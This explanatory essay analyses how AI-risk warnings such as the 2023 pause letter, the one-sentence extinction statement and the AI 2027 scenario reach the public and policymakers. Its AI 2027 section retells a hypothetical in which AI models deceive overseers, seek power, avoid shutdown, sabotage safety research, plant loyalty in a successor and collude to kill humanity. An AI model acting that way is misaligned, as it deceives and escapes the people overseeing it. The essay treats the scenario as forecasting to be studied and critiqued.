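# How AI catastrophe scenarios and expert warnings are used in public advocacy, and how non-specialists receive them

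## What these texts are and how their effects can be measured

Since 2023, AI researchers, company employees and campaign groups have published texts warning that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The texts range in length from a single sentence to a book. Most of the writers want governments to act. Because governments answer to voters, these writers also address non-specialists, meaning people with no professional knowledge of AI, including most lawmakers and journalists.

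A warning's accuracy is a separate question from its effect, because people can ignore an accurate warning and legislators can pass a law in response to a false one.

### The claim the texts share

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Engineers train such a system on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with aims that nobody intended. Many safety researchers expect that a capable system would try to stay switched on and gain resources whatever its final aim, because both help with almost any aim. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes this idea, called instrumental convergence, as fundamental to AI safety. The fear is that people would lose the ability to correct or stop the system. Losing it permanently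 would be an existential catastrophe, as would human extinction.

The other danger is that people use AI to cause great harm, which could happen even if the AI has no aims of its own. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to crush all opposition. The term "catastrophic risk" covers any very large harm of this kind, and existential risk is the most extreme form. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Field's examples of estimates for existential catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%.

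### Four forms of warning

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop, offered as one plausible path. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a well-known example. Such a story gives someone who cannot see how a chatbot could lead to human extinction a sequence of months, companies and decisions to follow, which makes the path easier to imagine. But each added step could go differently, so a more specific story is less likely to match events, and a reader can find it gripping while learning little about the odds.

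An open letter is a public text in which named signatories ask someone to do something. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Open letters rely on a signed demand, which a minister can accept or refuse and critics can attack.

An expert statement is a claim whose weight comes from the people who make or sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Experts who worry in private may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a long list of names removes that fear. The Center files the statement under "Open Letter" on its website, but unlike the pause letter, it proposes no measure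 and addresses no one in particular. People who disagree about remedies can therefore easily sign it together, but lawmakers get no guidance from it on what to do.

An insider's warning comes from a current or former employee of a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It carries weight because the insider has seen things that outsiders have not, and may have given up a salary, shares or a career to talk about them. Outsiders can seldom check what the insider saw, but they can more easily verify what the insider gave up. That sacrifice is decent evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the future.

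The forms mix in practice. Insiders sign open letters, and a campaign group may give a lawmaker both a scenario and a list of signatories.

### From a text to a law

For a warning to change the law through public opinion, people have to notice it (attention), accept its claims (belief), and then rank the issue high among their concerns (salience). A lawmaker has to take a public position, someone has to introduce a bill, and the legislature has to pass it. A warning can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

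People can read a lot about a letter without believing it, or believe it and still vote on the price of food. Lawmakers respond to what they think voters care about, which their staff have to guess. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, asked in April 2026 which three issues would matter most to Americans in the November midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93% of the staffers. Artificial intelligence and data centers were named by 6%, with almost no difference between the parties. Few offices at that point had reason to expect that voters would punish inaction on AI.

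Taking a public position also doesn't commit a politician to any particular bill. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, made no such commitment when he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Bills can fail even when most of the public supports them. In a 2024 explainer for the political science site Good Authority, Alex Kustov and James Dennison cite gun control in the United States, where polls show majorities in favour, but a smaller group of opponents cares far more, and its members vote, donate and write letters.

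Low salience also does not prove that a text had no effect on policy. A small group that cares intensely, which political scientists call an issue public, can move policy while most voters pay no attention. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on the debate over AI risk, describes a similar route, in which rival interpretations of AI become politically important once they produce coalitions and policy demands. A minister might even act on a scenario before the public has heard of it. The chain is therefore a checklist of things to look for.

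### Concern and salience

The link from belief to salience causes the most confusion, because polls on the two can seem to contradict each other. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

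The polling company Gallup asks a different kind of question, with no list of answers to choose from: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For its July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of about 1,200 adults, with a margin of error of four percentage points. In the September round, the same month as the AP-NORC poll, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate line for AI, and 1% named the nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology".

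Both results can be true. The AP-NORC question measures concern, since it asks people directly what they think of AI and doesn't make them weigh it against other priorities. Eight in ten respondents also wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Gallup's question comes closer to measuring salience, because respondents have to name AI unprompted, ahead of inflation and immigration.

It only comes closer, though. A person who fears losing a job to AI may well say "unemployment", and the answer would then count as an economic problem. The wording matters even more. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, took a sample of 906 US adults in 2009 and gave each of them, at random, one of four versions of the question. The answers changed a great deal as the question moved from the country to the world and from the present to the future:

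| Question | Named the economy or unemployment | Named global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 adults gave a similar result, with mentions of global warming or the environment rising from 2% under the first wording to 21% under the last. Warnings about AI catastrophe also describe a worldwide, future and preventable problem, so Gallup's wording probably understates how seriously people take the problem. The 1% is still good evidence that few Americans saw AI as the country's main problem in September 2026.

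Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers to questions about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue" and found them strikingly similar. Both sets of answers mostly reflected how bad conditions seemed at the time, so people can stop naming an issue when things are going well even if they still care a great deal about it. Kustov and Dennison point out that asking people to rate each issue separately has the opposite fault, because a respondent can call everything very important.

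### What each kind of evidence can show

| Link | Sign of success | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People have heard of the text | Readership figures, counts of news stories, polls |
| Belief | People accept its claims | Polls, survey experiments |
| Salience | People rank AI above other issues | Open-ended polls, ranking questions |
| Public position | A lawmaker speaks, writes or signs | Speeches, hearing transcripts, lists of signatories |
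| Bill | Someone introduces it | The bill and its sponsors |
| Law | The legislature passes it | Voting records, the final act |

Documents and voting records are the firmest evidence for the last three links because they show what a lawmaker did and when, though they show less about why. A bill that borrows a letter's wording, or a speech that quotes it, is much stronger evidence of a connection than a matching date. There is little research on what policymakers think. In early 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that focused on uses such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

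A single poll measures what people believe, or how much an issue is on their minds, at one time. A series of polls shows how this changes but not why. Surveying the same people before and after an event gives better evidence of the cause. At Harvard University in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate about a book on AI and extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The two surveys were so close together that the event probably caused the change. But the attendees had chosen to come and were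 already far more worried than the general public, and the second survey was too soon after the event to show whether the change lasted.

In a survey experiment, researchers test cause directly by randomly assigning people different texts, so that the groups differ only by chance, and then comparing their answers. Yeager and colleagues varied the wording of a question, and other researchers vary the warnings people read. Field gave each of 111 AI experts one of four readings: a vivid near-future scenario, an argument by a leading AI researcher, an older essay on the dangers of technology in general, or, as a baseline, a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. With only about 28 experts in each group, the study could detect a large effect but not a small one. Even a larger survey experiment would be limited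 because participants read the text they are given, while most of the public never opens it.

Campaign groups often use a cheaper method, the message test, in which people rate several messages or pick the one they find most convincing. This shows which message people prefer, but not whether it changed anyone's mind, because people tend to give high marks to statements they already agree with.

### Crediting one text with a change

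In an invented example, 40% of adults in a country say in February that they worry about AI. On 1 March, 500 scientists publish an open letter, and by April the figure is 50%. The organisers credit the letter. But in the same weeks, a company releases a much stronger chatbot and a large bank replaces 3,000 clerks with software. Nobody can tell from the two polls how much each event contributed to the rise. Comparing people who heard of the letter with people who did not would hardly help, since those who follow AI news were probably already more worried.

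Suppose that a pollster had run an experiment in February, before the letter came out. Of 5,000 people who read the letter, 43% said they were worried, compared with 41% of 5,000 others who read an article about gardening. Reading the letter added about two points, and most of the country never read it, so reading alone cannot explain a ten-point rise. News coverage of the letter might explain more of the rise, but the experiment did not test that.

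Events are a serious rival explanation in real cases too. Kustov and Dennison write that nobody fully understands why issues become more or less important to the public, but that events can shift public priorities whatever politicians say, as the arrival of covid-19 did. Some research finds that conditions in society often matter more than deliberate messaging.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might agree to halt work on superintelligence, says that the expert warnings of 2023 "triggered rapid political action", though it grants that growing concern does not necessarily change policy. Its evidence is the order of events: the pause letter and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023, a British summit on AI safety later that year, and an agreement in May 2024 to link national AI safety institutes. One would expect that order if the warnings had worked,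 but also if ministers had been reacting to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and, as Field notes, changed even experts' perceptions of how fast AI was advancing. Government papers that cite the letter, or a plan that officials rewrote after it appeared, would strengthen the claim.

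## The two open letters of 2023: a six-month pause and one sentence on extinction

Two American nonprofits published warnings about AI nine weeks apart in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months, but none announced that it would. The Center for AI Safety published one sentence about extinction and did not ask for any specific measure. By the end of October, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had each read the sentence aloud in a major speech.

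### What the pause letter asked for

The founders of the Future of Life Institute include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2023) described the institute as one of the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI. The institute dated its letter 22 March 2023 and released it about a week later, two weeks after OpenAI launched its GPT-4 model.

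The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and every important developer had to join. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Companies could keep selling their existing models and working on less powerful ones.

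During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. Any system built under the rules would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. The organisers also asked policymakers for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

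The organisers argued that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They presented the dangers as questions about whether society should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The organisers also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to slow the growth in computing power. They replied, "That point is now."

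Replying to critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff wrote that they believed the companies would like to pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. Staff thought six months was too short for anyone outside the leading group to catch up. They conceded that the governance work would take longer than that, but hoped the proposal would help "channel the political will" for it, so they valued the pause partly for the attention that asking for it would bring.

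Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that the request left unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute answered that the computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not specify one. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess which of its projects to stop.

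### False names and unwilling sources

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures. The most famous signatory was Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, which led some people to suspect that he wanted to slow down a competitor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

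Some of the early signatures were fake. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and people began adding others' names without their consent. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both appeared near the top. Altman's name was more startling because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirmed in Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both signatures were fake. The institute then tightened its checks and stated that all the signatories shown at the top of the list were genuine, but this left open how many of the thousands below them were real.

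A more serious objection came from researchers whose work the letter had cited in support. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote the first source in its notes, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the harm from AI comes from the people and companies that deploy it today. They listed exploited workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust chatbots too much and takes the blame off the companies that build them. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

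Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking. The letter's organisers raised propaganda and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so the critics went too far in charging that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. But they were right that it did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work had gone into the models. The institute responded that it took present harms seriously too.

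Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to how the organisers had used her work. She had argued that AI could worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate change without coming anywhere near human intelligence. Tegmark responded that citing a paper for one sentence only implies that its authors would endorse that sentence. Scholars normally cite one another this way, but readers of a campaign text are likely to assume that the distinguished sources it cites support the campaign.

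### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories, and the others filled in a written form.

Almost none of the signatories the students spoke to had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The students give no exact count, but they report that nobody had strong confidence that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Most respondents also did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter.

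Several signatories disagreed with the letter's text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the organisers had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a robotics researcher in South Africa, said he had weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

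They did share a wish to slow the race and to make some particular audience listen. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to slow down without looking weak. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators and thought a thousand signatures would change nothing unless they acted. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Vardi, despite his disagreements, valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

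Some respondents did want the pause the letter asked for. James Koppel, whose main worry is extinction, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all. Another struggled to think of any technology in history whose adoption would have gone worse with a six-month delay.

The study was a course project, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. They were early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so the tens of thousands who signed later may have been keener on the pause. Hindsight may also have affected the answers, because the students conducted the interviews some weeks after the launch, when no lab had paused, and few people like to admit that they expected something that did not happen. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of all signatories wanted a pause. But the respondents read and approved how the paper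 represented them, so the interviews are good evidence that serious experts signed a text they largely disagreed with. A long list of signatories shows how many people were willing to support a letter publicly, but it can hide a great deal of disagreement about what the letter asks for.

### One sentence, with nothing to refuse

The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May 2023. It read: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it.

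People were discussing many kinds of AI risk but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and the Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement short to help overcome this. The interviews with signatories of the pause letter suggest that a single sentence also gives potential signatories much less to dispute. Vardi could find something to dispute in almost every line of the pause letter, which ran to several paragraphs.

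The extinction statement leaves out nearly everything on which experts disagree. Signatories did not have to say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how AI would cause it, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who puts it at 50%. This widened the statement's appeal. Dori-Hacohen, who had complained two months earlier about the use of her research in the pause letter, signed it. The statement does not give her reasons, but nothing in it conflicts with her view that today's AI could worsen the danger of nuclear war. Two people in the interview study, Phillip Isola of MIT and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also signed.

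The heads of the companies that the pause would have stopped also signed the 22-word statement on extinction, which did not call for a pause. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed too. Altman had rejected the earlier letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the new statement hardly contained more nuance.

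The executives who signed publicly put their own industry's product in the same class as nuclear war. Listeners have some reason to believe this admission because it seems to go against the speakers' interests. But signing committed the executives to nothing, and it did no obvious harm to firms whose investors were betting on AI becoming extremely powerful.

The campaign group ControlAI has since reused the sentence on extinction in briefings for British lawmakers, and researchers have surveyed members of the public about why they reject it.

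### Officials answer the pause letter

The pause letter drew the first official replies. Within days, the institute claimed that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics principles. UNESCO had adopted those principles well before the letter.

On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence, published *A call to action on very powerful AI*. They wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention, though the letter's main request was to stop training for six months. One of the twelve, Dragoş Tudorache, called the request for a pause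 "unnecessarily alarmist", as Fox News reported.

Instead of a pause, the members promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked the American president and the president of the European Commission to convene a global summit. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, contains rules for general-purpose models. The letter may have added some pressure, but the members also attributed their rethink to the public's sudden access to powerful AI and the technology's rapid improvement over the previous year. Their text is firm evidence that the letter reached the people drafting the law, but much weaker evidence that it changed the law.

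The British government replied on the same day and was cooler. Paul Scully, a minister in the technology department, gave its response in a written answer to a member of Parliament, republished in full on the website Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Scully noted that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were real, and that some of the researchers cited in the letter had apparently raised concerns. He added that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". The organisers had named no country, but they had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. The Foreign Office made the same point when asked about seeking a six-month pause through the UN Security Council, and its answer, also on Parallel Parliament, made no commitment to seek one.

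Scully's answer shows how the false names and the quarrel over citations hurt the organisers. Both gave a minister a respectable reason to keep his distance from the letter, though neither had any bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. Scully did say that the government's plan for a central team to monitor AI risks was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. The government published that plan in a policy paper on 29 March, one day after the letter came out. Officials must have written it beforehand, so the resemblance is not evidence that the letter influenced them.

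### The sentence reaches two leaders' speeches

On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in London. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). By then the government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. All three executives signed the statement, so its effect on Sunak is hard to separate from that of their private meeting with him.

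On 7 June, the government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This plainly paraphrases the statement, although officials named neither it nor the Center, and wrote "dozens" when there were more than 350 signatories. They also linked the summit to a G7 meeting in Hiroshima in May and to Sunak's conversations with executives and other leaders. The statement helped them justify the summit, but it had been public for only eight days, which is little time to conceive such an event, and members of the European Parliament had suggested a summit in April.

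Sunak (2023) quoted the whole sentence on extinction in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before the summit. He argued mainly that leaders had a duty to act because many of the largest AI developers had joined in the warning. He also told the public not to lose sleep over the danger, noted that some experts think it will never happen, and promised not to "rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of the taskforce that the government had funded before the statement appeared.

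Some of these reservations did not reach the public. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) carried a headline ending "Sunak warns". The signatories had said only that the risk of extinction deserved priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without saying how large the risk was. The headline turned this into a claim about the risk's size and attributed it to Sunak, the prime minister, who had just called the extreme cases unlikely.

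The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from one country to another. They did not mention extinction, a pause or either of the two warnings. Apart from what British officials had written and said in the months before, only timing and theme link the declaration to the warnings.

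Afterwards, the government told members of Parliament that it had secured an agreement on government-led testing of models before their release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), it had also confirmed the new institute's funding for the rest of the decade and arranged further summits in South Korea and France. In a July answer, on Parallel Parliament, it had raised the possibility of going further by making companies report large training runs or obtain a licence for them, which is close to the tracking that the pause letter's organisers wanted. But that November's King's Speech, which sets out the British government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, began her answer with "No" when the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether to expect one that session.

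The European Commission made similar use of the sentence. In *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted it in full on 13 September and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then called for the AI Act to be adopted as soon as possible, although the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, two years before the statement. She also called for a global body on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the UN panel that assesses climate science. That proposal was closer in substance to the quotation, though she based it on the climate panel's record and on work already under way in the G7.

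### How much the design explains

Officials rejected the six-month pause. They didn't need to reject the sentence on extinction, because each leader could quote it and attach a different policy. After citing it, Sunak argued against rushing to regulate, while von der Leyen argued for passing a regulation quickly. Neither treated it as a reason to slow the training of AI. Sunak spoke of investing almost a billion pounds in a supercomputer, and von der Leyen offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

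With only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the extinction statement's friendlier reception came from leaving out a demand, because the texts also differed in other ways. The extinction statement carried the names of the leading developers, which Sunak used as his main argument, and it avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the pause letter. It also followed two months of argument over the pause, which had made AI risk a familiar political subject by the end of May and may have made a bare statement of concern look moderate by comparison. The effects of brevity and famous signatories are also hard to separate, since Altman would hardly have signed a demand that he stop work.

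The pause letter's results are easier to judge because anyone could check whether its request was met. It was not. The six months passed without a moratorium, and companies have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4. No comparable test exists for whether extinction risk has become a "global priority", so a government can repeat the one-sentence statement on extinction for years without anyone being able to show that it has broken a promise. The pause letter came closer to achieving what the interviewed signatories had hoped for. Most of them wanted politicians and the public to pay attention, and within three weeks twelve European lawmakers had cited the letter in a call for such attention.

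The Future of Life Institute kept making demands after the pause letter. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for three specific American policies on AI. By September 2025 it had replaced the six-month limit with conditions, in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

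## AI 2027: a scenario forecast and its readers

The organisers of the pause letter and the extinction statement did not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe. In April 2025, five authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of one way a catastrophe could happen. The story begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in late 2027. AI kills almost everyone by 2030 in one ending, and a handful of people stay in control in the other. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and in May the American vice president told an interviewer that he had read the scenario.

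### The authors and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he had written a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Those predictions gave readers a reason to take his next scenario seriously.

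Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which scores predictions of world events. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers. Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. He said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had volunteered part-time since the previous October.

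The authors wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the deadly ending first because they found it the most plausible, then returned to the branching point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control.

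### AI that speeds up AI research

AI 2027 uses a fictional American company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. The company concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. The scenario tracks this with a "progress multiplier", which compares the research progress OpenBrain makes in a week with what it would make without AI. At a multiplier of 4, a year's worth of research takes three months.

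| Date in the story | AI doing the research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with about 250,000 copies at work | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

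The multiplier matters most when it keeps rising. Suppose human researchers would need four years to make a series of discoveries. With a multiplier of 4, the first year's worth takes three months. If those discoveries raise the multiplier to 10, the second year's worth takes about five weeks. If further discoveries raise it to 25 and then 50, the third year's worth takes two weeks and the fourth takes one, so all four years of work take about five months. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

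The multiplier applies only to progress from better methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to methods and half to greater computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast. Research is also limited by the time and computing power that experiments take. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI.

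AI 2027 bases its story up to 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027 onwards, the story depends mainly on how AI affects its own development, and the authors had much less evidence for that. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, those events would take until the end of 2031.

### A theft, a hidden aim and a vote

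In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. The following February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The American president responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. China has half as much computing power for AI as OpenBrain alone, but it stays only about two months behind, so OpenBrain's leaders believe that any delay could let China overtake them.

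In the scenario, OpenBrain loses control of its models without noticing. The company gives them written rules, including one to be honest, but trains them mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Outside a few subjects where answers are easy to check, training rewards convincing lies as much as the truth. Agent-3 learns to look good to its overseers. Agent-4 develops its own aims, which AI 2027 summarizes as doing more AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown.

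Agent-4 works hard instead of trying to escape, because a trusted AI will get to design its successor. It plans to make that successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. OpenBrain's safety team finds clues, though each could have an innocent explanation. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tests of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated jobs.

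In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into separate endings depending on how they vote.

In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful to them. China, now frightened of its own AI as well as America's, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between themselves. In 2030 the AI they jointly designed kills nearly all humans with biological weapons, because people have become an obstacle to its factories.

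In the "slowdown" ending, two committee members vote differently, which reverses the 6–4 result. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, questions them separately and catches them contradicting one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that has to reason in English, which researchers can read. The researchers use this model to learn how to train a trustworthy one. To protect the lead, the president makes five rival American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. America and China make a deal in 2028, and by about 2030 a bloodless coup has overthrown the Chinese government. Most people live comfortably, but a tiny group controls the AIs.

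The hopeful "slowdown" ending is probably the less plausible of the two. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 would let the committee cut off its shared memory without fighting back, since it handled the company's cybersecurity and could have seen the decision coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at politics, or that the committee might act in secret. He also allowed that readers could count the objection against the slowdown ending.

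### Why detail persuades and misleads

A forecast with ten steps can fail at any of them. If each step has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Each step seems likely on its own, and few readers multiply the probabilities.

A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

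Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and asked another about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average, although the invasion was an extra condition. The invasion also supplied a cause, which makes an event easier to imagine. In *AI 2027*, the stolen weights and the two-month gap similarly explain why sensible officials might keep using an AI they have reason to distrust, but they make the exact story less likely.

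The fallacy does not show that the danger is small, because many of the steps could change without preventing the catastrophe. If the Chinese spies fail, DeepCent might still catch up on its own, and competition between American companies might put the same pressure on OpenBrain. If only four of the ten steps are essential, their combined chance is about 66%, again assuming 90% each. A sceptic has to show that one of the essential steps is unlikely, rather than an incidental detail of the plot.

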